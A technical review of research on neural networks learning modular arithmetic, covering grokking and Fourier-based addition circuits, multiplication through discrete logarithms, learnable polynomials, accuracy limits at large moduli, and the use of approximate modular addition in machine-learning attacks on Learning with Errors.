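Because the output shift is the sum of the two input shifts, each neuron slightly favors the right answer. A single neuron is very unreliable, but the random shifts make the errors of many neurons cancel. Swaroop built 40 such networks at each width for modulus 97, with these average accuracies:

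| Hidden neurons | Squaring | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 95.62% | 36.53% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 74.82% |
| 256 | 100.00% | 97.93% |
| 512 | 100.00% | 99.99% |

Swaroop also proves that the accuracy of the ReLU version becomes perfect as the number of neurons grows without limit. Good weights exist even at modest sizes, so when a trained network fails on this task, it is because training didn't find them.

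### How training finds the algorithm

Each neuron starts with random weights, which amount to a mixture of all frequencies. He et al. show that one frequency then grows exponentially faster than the others and soon dominates the neuron. A frequency is more likely to dominate if it starts out strong and its output shift is already close to the sum of its input shifts. Their proof covers networks that square their hidden values and start from very small weights, but they also observed single-frequency neurons in trained ReLU networks.

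Nanda and colleagues tracked the algorithm through a full training run. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorized. From then until about pass 9,400, the Fourier algorithm developed steadily while the test loss hardly changed. The test loss then fell suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay, which shrinks all parameters a little at each step, removed the memorized part. Grokking looks abrupt because memorization masks the algorithm's gradual development until this last stage.

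Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other pressure toward simple solutions. But Power and colleagues trained a network on division for a million steps without weight decay, and it eventually grokked.

Swaroop makes a stronger claim, that a network has largely encoded the right algorithm by the time it has memorized its training data. Swaroop trained perceptrons with 256 ReLU neurons on 30% of the addition table modulo 97, then extracted only the main frequency and the shifts from each neuron and built new networks with clean waves in place of the learned weights. The new input weights were square waves, because the trained ones looked more like square waves than cosines. When the original networks first reached 99% training accuracy, they got almost no held-out sums right, but the networks rebuilt from them got 85.2% right.

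The paper's headline figure of 95.8% comes from a different case, in which networks trained to the end on data with 30% wrong answers and never grokked. These networks scored 0.4%, and 95.8% is the score of their rebuilt versions.

Applying the same procedure to random weights gives an accuracy of about 1 in 97, the same as guessing, so the frequencies and shifts must come from training. But the procedure itself also contributes a lot, because it gives every neuron a clean wave of the same strength and sets all biases (constant offsets) to zero. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths and biases, the accuracy of the networks rebuilt from the memorization stage dropped to between 37% and 63%. I would therefore claim only that a memorizing network already has most of the right frequencies and shifts but can't yet use them to add.

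### How much of the table does training need?

Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the table modulo 113, about 3,830 sums, and Swaroop trained on 30% modulo 97, about 2,820 sums. Experiments with smaller moduli tend to use a larger share. The grokking run by He and colleagues used 75% of the table modulo 23, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) used 60% modulo 31. Swaroop also trained on 30% of the table for seven other moduli, and the networks became nearly perfect for all of them except the smallest, 61.

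This pattern would make sense if the number of examples needed grows more slowly than the table, which has p² entries. Huang and Li's theory suggests that the number is closer to p. They prove that with about p training examples, up to logarithmic factors, any sine network of small fixed width that fits its training data will have a low average error on new sums. Common training methods fail with far fewer than p examples. But the upper bound assumes that training finds a perfect fit, and it omits constants that could be large. The experiments at moduli 97 and 113 used about 30p examples.

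Part of the difference may come from how training begins. According to a 2024 analysis by Mohamadi and colleagues, cited by Huang and Li, a network learning two-term addition starts in a "kernel regime", where its internal features barely change, and learns useful features only later. Weight decay, a form of regularization, also helps. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed, compared with most other training changes they tried.

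Symmetry also makes the task easier than the size of the training set suggests. Since a + b = b + a, a network that ignores the order of its inputs also learns the mirror image of every training pair it learns. The network of He and colleagues is built this way, and during the memorization stage it was already right on these mirror images while failing on other held-out pairs. With 75% of the table in training, about three quarters of the held-out pairs are mirror images of training pairs, so only about 6% of the table is new to the network.

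### Are the trained networks exact?

Some are, but the usual criteria for success don't show it. Power and colleagues timed generalization by the moment when accuracy on held-out entries first reached 99%. In the division experiment, 1% of the held-out half is about 46 wrong entries. Sager and colleagues count a network as grokking once its test accuracy passes 95%, which allows 19 errors among some 384 held-out pairs. Final accuracies are higher, and because the tables are small, one can convert them into numbers of wrong sums:

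| Work | Modulus | Share used in training | Networks | Final held-out accuracy | Wrong held-out pairs per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | 113 | 30% | 5 | near 100% | 0 of 8,939 |
| Swaroop | 97 | 30% | 15 | 99.98% | about 1 of 6,586 |
| Sager and colleagues, standard training | 31 | 60% | 3 | 99.8% | about 1 of 384 |
| Sager and colleagues, modified training | 31 | 60% | 3 | 97.6% | about 9 of 384 |

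The zero in the first row follows from the test loss, which was about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for all five networks. The loss on each sum is −ln of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. If the network outputs a wrong answer, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. One wrong answer among the 8,939 test sums would therefore make the average loss at least 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, more than 300 times the measured value. The networks also got all their training pairs right, so they were exact on the entire addition table.

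Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) reached the same result for the main network in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They compared its answers with those of the Fourier algorithm, which always gives the right sum, and found no disagreement. They report an error rate of at most 0.000335 with 95% confidence. By the 3/n rule, that corresponds to about 8,940 tests without a mismatch, which is the number of held-out pairs. However, when they rounded the network's intermediate values to one decimal place, the second of its three stages disagreed with the algorithm on essentially every input, although the final answers were still right.

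He and colleagues also report 100% accuracy modulo 23, but their network trained on the whole table and may have memorized it.

Sager and colleagues' networks learned an exact method but made some errors because they carried it out with a little too much noise. In the modified version of training, every neuron in the first hidden layer receives a learning signal of the same size. This spreads the calculation over about 254 of the layer's 256 neurons instead of 154, without changing the algorithm. Both versions make some mistakes on held-out pairs, but when Sager and colleagues fitted the trigonometric formula to the scores and used the formula alone, it got every held-out pair right.

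Even one wrong sum in 6,586 would be too many in a verifier. With a table this small, one can find and correct the few wrong entries, though ordinary software could just as well store all the answers. Neither method is practical modulo 974,269. At that modulus, a single frequency also separates the right answer from the nearest wrong one by only 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

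## Can networks also learn multiplication, powers and polynomials?

The Fourier algorithm for addition works because adding remainders amounts to adding angles. The connection to angles is less obvious for multiplication, but multiplying nonzero remainders modulo a prime is equivalent to addition once the remainders are relabeled, and small networks learn it nearly as well. Networks learn some polynomials perfectly but fail on others that differ by a single term.

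### Multiplication modulo a prime

Every prime p has a generator, a number whose powers run through all the remainders except zero. One generator modulo 7 is 5:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The next power, 5⁶, is 1 again, so exponents wrap around at 6, which is p − 1. To multiply 6 by 2, we add their exponents, 3 and 4, to get 7, which is 1 modulo 6. The product is therefore 5¹ = 5, which matches direct multiplication, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. A number's exponent is called its discrete logarithm. Zero is not a power of 5, so it has no discrete logarithm, and the 13 of 49 pairs that contain a zero need a separate rule.

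This relabeling makes the task no harder for a network that receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. The multiplication table of 1 to 112 modulo 113 is the addition table modulo 112 with its rows, columns and answers renamed. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of that table, with the settings Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. The network generalized between passes 9,000 and 14,000 and then got 100% of the other 8,781 pairs right. Its embedding gave each number an angle proportional to the number's logarithm, and the later layers ran the Fourier algorithm on those angles.

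When Nguyen sorted the numbers by logarithm, four frequencies stood out in a multiplication network, and 496 of its 512 neurons each followed a single frequency. About 80% of the networks that Nguyen trained from different random starting points used this method. With the numbers in their usual order, the network appeared to use all frequencies about equally, which is what Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) had found earlier in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*.

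For addition with a prime modulus, any single frequency separates the right answer from all the others, if only barely. The exponents here wrap around at 112, which isn't prime, so some frequencies leave ties. Nguyen's network used the frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. The three even ones give equal scores to exponents 56 apart, which belong to a number c and its negative, 113 − c. Only frequency 47 separates them. With equal weights, the right answer still scores 4, comfortably above the best wrong answer's 3.13.

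Suitable weights can also be written down directly. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) took the formula for addition from Gromov (2023), *Grokking modular arithmetic*, replaced each number with its logarithm, and added a neuron for zero. When they trained a perceptron on half of the multiplication table modulo 97, it ended up with similar weights.

The long delay before generalization depends on the training method. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) rescales each gradient so that training moves equally fast along all of the gradient's main directions. Networks trained this way learned modular multiplication after a few passes through the data, while those trained with ordinary gradient descent stalled for a long time first.

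The size of the prime is a more serious limit. The network's embedding stores a logarithm for every number, which is easy for 112 numbers but impractical for the 2³¹ or more elements of the fields used in proof protocols. Computing the logarithms on demand doesn't help with very large primes, because it is so hard that Diffie-Hellman key exchange relies on that difficulty for its security.

### Composite moduli

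If the modulus is not prime, multiplication can destroy information. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12, so the product and the factor 3 don't determine the other factor. Discrete logarithms also no longer cover the whole multiplication table.

Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Multiplication Beyond Groups* by training a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table modulo 165. Since 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, the Chinese remainder theorem lets one multiply the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11 separately. Sorting the numbers by which of these remainders are zero gives eight regions. The largest contains the 80 numbers that have inverses. Another contains the ten multiples of 15 that are not multiples of 11, such as 30 and 45. Only their remainder modulo 11 varies, so they multiply among themselves exactly as the nonzero remainders modulo 11 do. In this region 45 acts as 1, because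 it leaves remainder 1 modulo 11. For example, 45 × 30 = 1,350, which leaves remainder 30 modulo 165.

Each region is therefore a group, with its own version of 1 and an inverse within the region for every member. Chen and colleagues propose that the network first works out which region the product belongs to and then runs a version of the Fourier algorithm inside it. The embeddings cluster by region, and one attention head follows the region boundaries. The proposed formula explains 71% to 99% of the variation in the scores, depending on the region, and does worst in the largest one. The corresponding figure for addition modulo 113 was 95%. As Chen and colleagues stress, all this evidence is correlational, because they have not yet tested the account by removing or altering parts of the network.

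Networks can also split modular addition by the prime factors of the modulus. *Prime Fourier Embeddings* (2026) describes networks with a separate channel for each of the eight primes from 3 to 23, trained to add modulo products of these primes, such as 15 or 385. Switching off the channel for a prime that divides the modulus lowered accuracy by 29 to 88 percentage points. For other primes, the drop was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 77% of the set-ups.

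The division into groups requires a square-free modulus, one that no prime divides twice. About 61% of whole numbers are square-free, but 8 isn't. Modulo 8, the numbers 2 and 6 form a region, but 2 × 2 and 2 × 6 both equal 4, which lies outside it, so the region isn't a group. Chen and colleagues leave moduli that aren't square-free to future work.

### Fields with 2^k elements

The field with eight elements avoids this problem. Its seven nonzero elements are all powers of one generator, and their exponents add modulo 7. In the field of 256 elements that AES uses, exponents add modulo 255. Small networks should therefore learn these multiplication tables about as easily as those of prime fields, but very few experiments seem to have tested this.

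Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *From Symmetry to Invariance*, come closest, with fields of 8 and 16 elements. They study whether a model can handle a change of notation. One can write the eight elements as three-bit strings in 168 ways, one for each choice of basis, and these produce 56 different multiplication tables, each shared by three bases. For every table, they trained on all 64 products in two of the bases and tested on the third. Their best method reached near-perfect accuracy. But each test table had already appeared in full during training, so the result shows that a model can match a new notation to a known table but leaves open whether it can fill in products it has never seen.

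### Powers

Logarithms also simplify powers. For example, 4 is 5² modulo 7, so 4⁵ is 5¹⁰. Exponents of 5 repeat modulo 6, and 10 is 4 modulo 6, so the answer is 5⁴ = 2. Raising to a power modulo p is thus multiplication modulo p − 1, followed by a lookup. In preliminary work, Nguyen trained a two-layer transformer that reached 100% accuracy on aᵇ modulo 41. The underlying multiplication is modulo 40, which is not square-free, and Nguyen has not yet worked out how the network does it.

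Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, set a harder task in which the modulus is also an input. Their four-layer transformer received a and b of up to a million and a modulus c of up to 100, with a and b written in base 1,000, and had to output aᵇ modulo c. They compared four ways of choosing the training examples, always testing on a and b drawn uniformly, with the examples balanced so that each answer was equally common:

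| Choice of a and b in training | Answers left as they fall | Answers balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 13.17% | 28.14% |
| Log-uniform | 80.39% | 79.16% |

Under log-uniform sampling, half the numbers are below 1,000, compared with one in a thousand under uniform sampling. Africa and colleagues attribute the gain to more balanced answers, since small answers dominate the uniform data. That can't be the main reason, because balancing the answers directly raised accuracy only to 28%. The small cases themselves probably help, as a network can learn the pattern from low powers of small numbers. The choice of examples also matters for multiplication. Saxena and colleagues cite work by Charton and Kempe in which repeating training examples made transformers better at modular multiplication.

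The model learned whole moduli at a time. Between passes 1,725 and 1,750, its accuracy for 23, 46, 69 and 92, the multiples of 23 up to 100, rose from about 20% to 100%. A power modulo 46 can be worked out from the same power modulo 23 and modulo 2, and the result modulo 2 depends only on whether the base is odd or even. Once the model can handle 23, it therefore needs to learn little more to handle the other multiples. Accuracy jumped similarly for the multiples of 31, 39 and 47. An overall accuracy of 80% probably combines moduli that the model handles almost perfectly with others that it has hardly learned.

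The errors were also systematic. Africa and colleagues tested an early version of the model, which had 30% accuracy on their validation data, on 10,012 examples whose correct answer was 91. It answered 19 every time, though only 512 of the examples were distinct. On a larger set without duplicates, the most common wrong answer was 1, which the model gave mainly for rare inputs.

### Which polynomials can a network learn?

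Doshi and colleagues trained two-layer perceptrons with 5,000 squaring neurons on half of the value table of a polynomial in a and b. They tested pairs of polynomials that differ by one term. Every network fitted its training data perfectly, but the accuracies on the held-out half were very different:

| Polynomial | Modulo 97 | Modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| (4a + b²)³ | 100% | 100% |
| (4a + b²)³ + ab | 2.27% | 1.89% |
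| (2a + 3b)⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| (2a + 3b)⁴ − a² | 3.93% | 7.17% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² | 100% | 100% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² − b | 72.32% | 2.64% |

They conjecture that a network generalizes perfectly if the polynomial has the form

h(g₁(a) + g₂(b))

where g₁, g₂ and h are any functions on the field. For (4a + b²)³, g₁ multiplies by 4, g₂ squares, and h cubes. The value table is then an addition table with its rows, columns and answers relabeled, though several rows or answers may share a label. An extra term such as ab ties the two inputs together in a way that no relabeling can undo. Doshi and colleagues also count multiplication as having this form, with logarithms for g₁ and g₂. That is slightly loose, because logarithms add modulo p − 1 instead of p, and zero has none.

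A simple shortcut could explain the apparent exception of 72%. Modulo 97, every nonzero cube has three cube roots, so each row of the table appears three times. With half the table used for training, there is a 75% chance that the training set includes at least one of a held-out entry's two copies. A network that learned only which rows are identical would reach about 75% accuracy. Modulo 23, every number has exactly one cube root, so there are no copies, and accuracy falls to 2.64%.

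Furuta and colleagues looked for the smallest share of the table that a one-layer transformer needs, with modulus 97 and up to 300,000 training steps:

| Polynomial | Smallest training share that worked |
|---|---|
| (a + b)², a² − b², (a + b)³ | 30% |
| a² − b | 40% |
| ab + b, (a − b)³ | 50% |
| a² + ab + b² | 80% |
| a³ + ab | 90% |

The last two don't have the conjectured form, but the transformer learned them when given enough of the table. Which polynomials a network can learn therefore depends partly on the amount of training data. For a² + ab + b², symmetry may explain much of the success. Swapping a and b or changing both signs leaves the value unchanged, so most entries belong to groups of four with the same value. With 80% of the table in training, a network using only these symmetries would get about 99% of the held-out entries right. This explanation doesn't apply to a³ + ab,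 which has neither symmetry.

Relabeling can make a task harder for this transformer too, because it uses one embedding for both inputs. The polynomial ab + b equals (a + 1)b, which is ordinary multiplication with one input shifted by 1, but the transformer needed 50% of the table to learn it, compared with 30% for multiplication.

Furuta and colleagues explain their results by whether a polynomial is "factorizable", meaning built from powers of a + b or a − b. In the usual sense, a² + ab + b² does factor modulo 97, as (a − 35b)(a − 61b), so factoring alone doesn't make a polynomial easy. They also found that training on a² + b² and (a + b)² at the same time helped the transformer learn a² + ab + b² from only 30% of the table. This makes sense because the third polynomial is half the sum of the other two.

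Doshi and colleagues used their formulas to build networks that compute the hard polynomials, with one small network for each product of powers and another to add the results. Between the two stages, a sharpening step pushes each intermediate result close to a single definite number, so small errors don't carry over. These networks got every entry right for six polynomials that networks could not learn through ordinary training, such as 2a⁴b + a²b² + 3ab³ modulo 97, so the failures come from training, as they do with addition.

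The conjecture remains unproved, but a theorem exists for a much more restricted kind of network. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (Kam, Cadet et al., 2026) studies two-layer networks that place each input on a circle in the complex plane and raise weighted sums of these points to a fixed power k. The output of such a network combines only k + 1 fixed waves, however wide the network is. It can therefore compute ma + nb, for small nonnegative m and n, only if m + n = k. On other tasks it can't even memorize the training data. This rule correctly predicted the outcome of 584 of 585 training runs, and the one exception matched the prediction after longer training.

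Kam and colleagues describe their theorem as having the same form as the conjecture, but it separates learnable from unlearnable tasks differently. When they let the network learn its own input positions, it mastered 38 of 39 tasks, including a² + b², and failed only on ab. Such a network can relabel its inputs but not its answers, so it cannot use the logarithm trick. By the same argument, it cannot learn (a + b)², which contains the term 2ab, yet Furuta and colleagues' transformer learned that task easily. Ordinary ReLU networks also learned ab in Kam and colleagues' comparison, after the usual delay.

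### Polynomials given as input

Each network above learned one fixed polynomial and took only a and b as inputs. A network for a sum-check verifier would also need the coefficients and the point as inputs, because both change in every round. A polynomial of degree 3 in one variable has four coefficients. Together with the point, they give 8.6 billion possible inputs even modulo 97, compared with 9,409 for a fixed polynomial in a and b.

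For small primes, the construction of Doshi and colleagues could evaluate polynomials given as input. Their product networks multiply powers of two inputs, so one of them can compute cx³ from a coefficient c and a point x, and the adding network can then sum the terms. The weights would again be set by formula. Published experiments that train a network for this task seem to be rare.

The closest evidence is on multiplying polynomials. Kera, Arakawa and Sato (2025), in *CALT*, trained a transformer on 100,000 examples to multiply several short polynomials in x and y. It got 31.7% of 1,000 test products completely right when the coefficients were modulo 7, and 81.2% when they were ordinary integers, although the integer inputs had coefficients from a slightly smaller range, −2 to 2. Having the transformer write out the partial products first raised its accuracy modulo 7 to 74.2%.

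If errors were independent, getting 31.7% of 13-term products completely right would correspond to about 92% accuracy per term. *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases* (2023) reports a similar weakness in a harder task, rewriting systems of polynomial equations in a standard form that is easier to solve. Transformers did worse with coefficients from a finite field than with rational or real ones. They usually identified which terms belong in the answer but had trouble with the finite-field coefficients.

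## What happens to accuracy as the modulus and the number of terms grow?

Neural networks can add hundreds of numbers at moduli in the thousands, but usually only approximately. As the modulus grows, their outputs stay close to the right answer, but fewer are exactly correct. More terms also lower accuracy, though less steeply. Nearly all the evidence concerns addition, because networks fail at multiplication on much smaller problems.

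### From tokens to angles

If each remainder has its own token, a network has to learn a separate vector for each one. With 256 entries per vector, the input vectors need about 66,000 parameters modulo 257, 249 million modulo 974,269, and 545 billion modulo the 31-bit KoalaBear prime. A larger modulus also leaves fewer examples of each number in a training set of a given size. A million random sums of 16 terms modulo 974,269 contain each number only about 16 times and each possible answer about once.

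*SALSA FRESCA* (Stevens, Wenger and colleagues, 2024) uses moduli of 35 bits and more, and introduces an angular embedding to avoid the large vocabularies that these moduli would require. The embedding represents each number as two coordinates in both the input and the output, so the network's size no longer depends on the modulus, and the network doesn't have to learn from examples which numbers are neighbors.

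The gain is large. After a million training sums of 16 terms modulo 257, Kikuchi and colleagues measured an exact-match accuracy of 21.7% with tokens and 99.4% with angles. Most of the benefit seems to come from the output side. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Modular Arithmetic at Scale*, the first version of their paper, tried all four combinations on sums of 20 terms modulo 769:

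| Input | Output | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Angles | Angles | 98.2% |
| Tokens | Angles | 92.8% |
| Angles | Tokens | 56.3% |
| Tokens | Tokens | 0.5% |

They suggest that a network can learn the circular arrangement of its inputs by itself, which is what the small addition networks do.

### Easier sums for training

Using angles is not enough on its own, because training stalls on sums that wrap around the modulus many times. After training on 614 million random sums of 20 terms modulo 257, the network in the first version got 0.4% right, the same as guessing. Both methods that work reduce the number of wrap-arounds during training.

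Saxena and colleagues replaced some terms in the training sums with zeros. The probability of z zeros was proportional to 1/√(z + 1), so most sums were nearly full, but about a third of the 20-term sums had ten or fewer nonzero terms. The network learned the short sums first and the full ones later. For a 12-layer transformer trained on 614.4 million sums, accuracy on 100,000 random test sums rose from 0.4% to 99.9%. Part of this gain came from adding just 100,000 training sums whose average term was unusually small or large. Modulo 3,329, these raised exact-match accuracy from 31.7% to 57.0%, while 100,000 extra ordinary sums made no difference.

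Their other change was to the loss. The plain loss is the squared distance between the network's output and the right point on the circle. Early in training, the output hardly depends on the input, and the best constant guess for answers spread evenly around a circle is its center, where the angle means nothing. They therefore added a penalty

α(r² + 1/r²)

where r is the output's distance from the center and α is a small constant. The penalty is smallest at r = 1, on the circle itself, and grows without limit toward the center. Over four runs on 20 terms modulo 257, average accuracy was 99.8% with the penalty and 77.2% without it. In the revised version, which used a smaller network and a different training recipe, Saxena and colleagues found that the plain loss did just as well on sums of 16 or 32 terms, so the penalty matters mainly when training is at risk of failing.

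Kikuchi and colleagues objected that the training sums now differ from the test sums, which rarely contain a zero. They leave the terms unchanged and, in a share r of cases, make the target the remainder modulo Kq instead of q, with K between 4 and 9 and r between 0.1 and 0.4. For example, if 64 terms add up to 8,192, the remainder is 225 modulo 257 and 996 modulo 1,028, which is 4 × 257. The sum wraps around about a quarter as many times modulo 1,028, and the remainder still determines the one modulo 257, since 996 leaves 225 when divided by 257. In the angular version, each number gets a point on two circles, one per modulus, and only the circle for q counts in the test.

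They trained four-layer transformers on up to a million sums, with ten passes through the data, and tested them on a million random sums. They picked K and r in trials with 100,000 training sums, and also reported the range over all 24 combinations. The exact-match accuracies with a million training sums were:

| Terms | Modulus | Auxiliary modulus, chosen K and r | Range over K and r | Sparse training |
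|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97 | 99.9% | 99.7–100% | 92.6% |
| 16 | 257 | 99.4% | 97.4–99.8% | 63.8% |
| 16 | 433 | 98.5% | 90.2–99.4% | 45.7% |
| 32 | 97 | 99.6% | 98.0–99.9% | 81.1% |
| 32 | 257 | 88.5% | 84.3–99.0% | 44.9% |
| 32 | 433 | 92.2% | 61.8–94.4% | 27.7% |
| 64 | 97 | 97.4% | 91.8–99.5% | 58.7% |
| 64 | 257 | 81.1% | 64.7–94.1% | 23.4% |
| 64 | 433 | 53.8% | 34.0–78.4% | 11.4% |

The auxiliary modulus is more accurate in every row, but ten passes is short training for the sparse method. In the revised version, Saxena and colleagues used only 100,000 distinct sums of 16 terms modulo 257 but went through them a thousand times, and 99.3% of outputs came within 0.5% of the modulus. The sparse method also depends heavily on details of the network, which Kikuchi and colleagues varied for sums of 8 terms modulo 97, using tokens. In one case, removing the constant offsets cut its accuracy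 from 74.9% to 1.2%. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the sparse method reached 98.5%, while the auxiliary modulus did not exceed 92.5% in any of the 16 configurations. The auxiliary modulus is clearly more robust and learns faster, but a well-tuned sparse method may be as accurate. The first version's 97.8% for 100 terms modulo 257 is still well above 81.1% for 64 terms, though the first version's network had three times as many layers and processed about 60 times as many examples.

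### Close but wrong

The first version reported exact-match accuracy next to accuracy within 0.5% of the modulus, in that order here:

| Terms | Modulo 257 | Modulo 769 | Modulo 3,329 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% / 100.0% | 98.2% / 100.0% | 57.0% / 100.0% |
| 100 | 97.8% / 99.9% | 70.6% / 99.8% | 20.7% / 99.8% |
| 256 | 95.8% / 99.8% | 52.8% / 99.5% | 16.4% / 99.6% |
| 384 | 75.2% / 98.2% | 35.2% / 97.7% | 8.6% / 98.1% |

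Starting from 20 terms modulo 257, increasing the number of terms about thirteenfold lowers exact-match accuracy by 4 percentage points, while increasing the modulus thirteenfold lowers it by 43. The second number in each cell barely changes, but under that measure 33 different answers count as correct modulo 3,329, compared with three modulo 257.

Rounding gives the right remainder only if the angle is off by less than half a step, which is π/q radians or 180/q degrees. This limit is 0.70 degrees for modulus 257, 0.23 for 769 and 0.05 for 3,329. If the errors follow a bell curve, the accuracies for 256 terms imply standard deviations of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.26 degrees, respectively. So the typical error stays about the same or falls slightly as the modulus grows, but the limit shrinks much faster.

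Training does little to close this gap. Modulo 974,269, an error of half a step adds only about 10⁻¹¹ to the squared distance. The smallest average squared distance in the first version was 3 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 300,000 times as large, and the training signal weakens as the network gets closer to the right answer. Giving each answer its own score doesn't help either. When Saxena and colleagues tried this in the revised version, the scores formed a bell curve around the right answer with a width of about 1% of the modulus, or some 10,000 candidates at the largest modulus.

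For that modulus, both groups report only tolerance accuracy. In the revised version, 99.7% of outputs for 16 terms came within 0.5%. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1,640, and the network would give the exact sum roughly once in 4,000 attempts. For 128 terms modulo 974,269, Kikuchi and colleagues report that 97.0% of outputs came within 5% after a million training sums. That tolerance accepts more than 97,000 answers, about a tenth of the total, so the sparse method's score of 9.5% with the same data is no better than guessing. With ten million sums, the sparse method scored 93.9%. (The paper's abstract gives these figures for 64 terms and a tenth of the data, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

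Multiplication scales far worse than addition, because multiplying two numbers doesn't add their angles. For products of 16 numbers, Saxena and colleagues returned to encoding numbers as tokens. Modulo 257, 98% of outputs came within 1% of the modulus, but modulo 3,329 only 3% did, compared with 2% for guessing. Some tasks that mix addition and multiplication remain learnable at small moduli. Their transformer computed (a₁ + … + a₁₆)² + a₁ modulo 257 exactly in 95.1% of cases, although the extra a₁ means the expression doesn't have the form that Doshi and colleagues conjectured two-layer perceptrons need.

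### The precision limit

With a 31-bit modulus, even a perfectly trained network would have trouble, because neighboring points on the circle are about 3 × 10⁻⁹ apart, while single-precision (32-bit) numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. At 45 degrees, where both coordinates are about 0.71, more than a dozen neighboring remainders share the same pair of stored coordinates. The network receives identical inputs for these remainders, so training cannot teach it to tell them apart. Neighbors stay distinct only close to the four points where the circle crosses an axis, because one coordinate is near zero there and the format has finer steps.

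Modulo 974,269, neighboring residues are still about 100 single-precision steps apart, so single precision isn't what limits the existing experiments. Double precision would be enough to distinguish neighbors in a 31-bit field, but not in the 61-bit and 64-bit fields in use. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, neighbors begin to round to the same value at moduli in the low thousands.

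Rounding inside the network also reduces accuracy. With exact real numbers, Huang and Li's two sine neurons can handle sums of any length, whereas a ReLU network must get wider in proportion to the number of terms. But when a sine neuron adds 256 random terms, its angle builds up to about 128 full turns, or 800 radians, where single-precision numbers are 6 × 10⁻⁵ apart. This spacing is too coarse for moduli much above 100,000.

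### Digits and small remainders

These limits come from encoding the whole answer as one angle. A 31-bit number can also be written as five base-81 digits, and choosing one of 81 digits tolerates a lot of noise. The transformers in *SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used such digits. They learned to add a fixed selection of up to four inputs with more than 99.5% accuracy at moduli of up to 29 bits. With six or eight inputs, their accuracy was above 85% at moduli of up to 22 bits. They did not reach high accuracy with more than eight inputs.

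Writing numbers as digits therefore removes the precision limit but not the wrap-arounds. In ordinary addition, the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of its terms. Modulo 97, however, 60 + 30 is 90 and 60 + 40 is 3, so even the last digit depends on whether the total has reached 97. Some moduli, such as powers of 2, can be easier. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer, trained on number sequences modulo 2,048, that grouped the numbers by their remainders modulo 2, 4 and higher powers of 2, which are given by their last binary digits. A prime modulus has no smaller remainders of this kind.

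*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reviews FoNE, an encoding that represents a number by sine and cosine waves. FoNE reads each decimal digit by comparing the output with the patterns for 0 to 9. These patterns are directions on a circle, 36 degrees apart, so small errors do not change the digit. However, the paper notes that wave encodings are poorly suited to multiplication.

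Another option is to compute several small remainders and combine them using the Chinese remainder theorem. *Applying the Residue Number System to Network Inference* (2017) uses the moduli 127, 129, 255 and 257, which together cover a 28-bit range, though converting back takes a lot of computation. For a prime field, the small remainders must determine the full total before it is reduced modulo p. A sum of 64 terms modulo KoalaBear can reach 1.4 × 10¹¹, and the six primes from 71 to 97 cover that range. Kikuchi and colleagues got 97.4% of 64-term sums modulo 97 right. At that accuracy for each prime, and with independent errors, all six remainders would be right 85% of the time. One wrong remainder would make the total wrong, but adding a seventh prime, 101, would expose any single error because the reconstructed total would be larger than any possible sum.

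Software can also combine several approximate answers into one exact answer. Suppose a network adds 16 terms modulo q = 974,269 to within 0.5% of q. Ordinary software multiplies every term by 50 modulo q, and the network adds them again. Combined with the first output, the new one narrows the sum to within 0.01% of q. Repeating this with multipliers of 2,500 and 125,000 leaves only one possible value. If each of the four outputs is within the tolerance 99.7% of the time, the final answer is right at least 98.8% of the time. These figures are calculated, and nobody seems to have tested the scheme. In both schemes, the software around the network does more exact arithmetic than it would need to add the numbers directly.

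### Why near answers are enough to attack Learning with Errors

In Learning with Errors, the problem that Saxena and colleagues wanted to attack, the goal is to find a secret list s of n numbers modulo q. The attacker sees many random lists a, each with a value

b = a·s + e modulo q

Here a·s is the sum of the products of matching entries in a and s, and e is a small random error with a standard deviation of about 3. Several new encryption standards that should withstand quantum computers rely on the difficulty of this problem. If the secret s contains only zeros and ones, b is the sum of some entries of a, plus the error, which is why the attackers care about modular addition.

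Wenger and colleagues train a transformer to predict b from a, then add q/2 to one entry of a and see how the prediction changes. If the matching entry of the secret is 0, b stays the same, and if it is 1, b shifts by q/2. A network that is off by 5% can easily distinguish the two cases, and a much less accurate one can do so by averaging over many lists. They began recovering the secret this way once 30% of predictions fell within 10% of the modulus from the correct value, compared with 20% for random guessing.

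Even someone who knew the secret would usually fail to predict b exactly, because an error with a standard deviation of 3 is zero only about 13% of the time. The noise is much larger in the attack described in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026). A preparatory step shrinks most entries of a but amplifies the errors until their spread is 70% to 90% of that of random values. The attack still works on sparse secrets, which are mostly zeros. For 256-bit secrets and a 20-bit modulus, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues estimate that it recovers 98% of secrets with 33 ones and 38% of those with 70.

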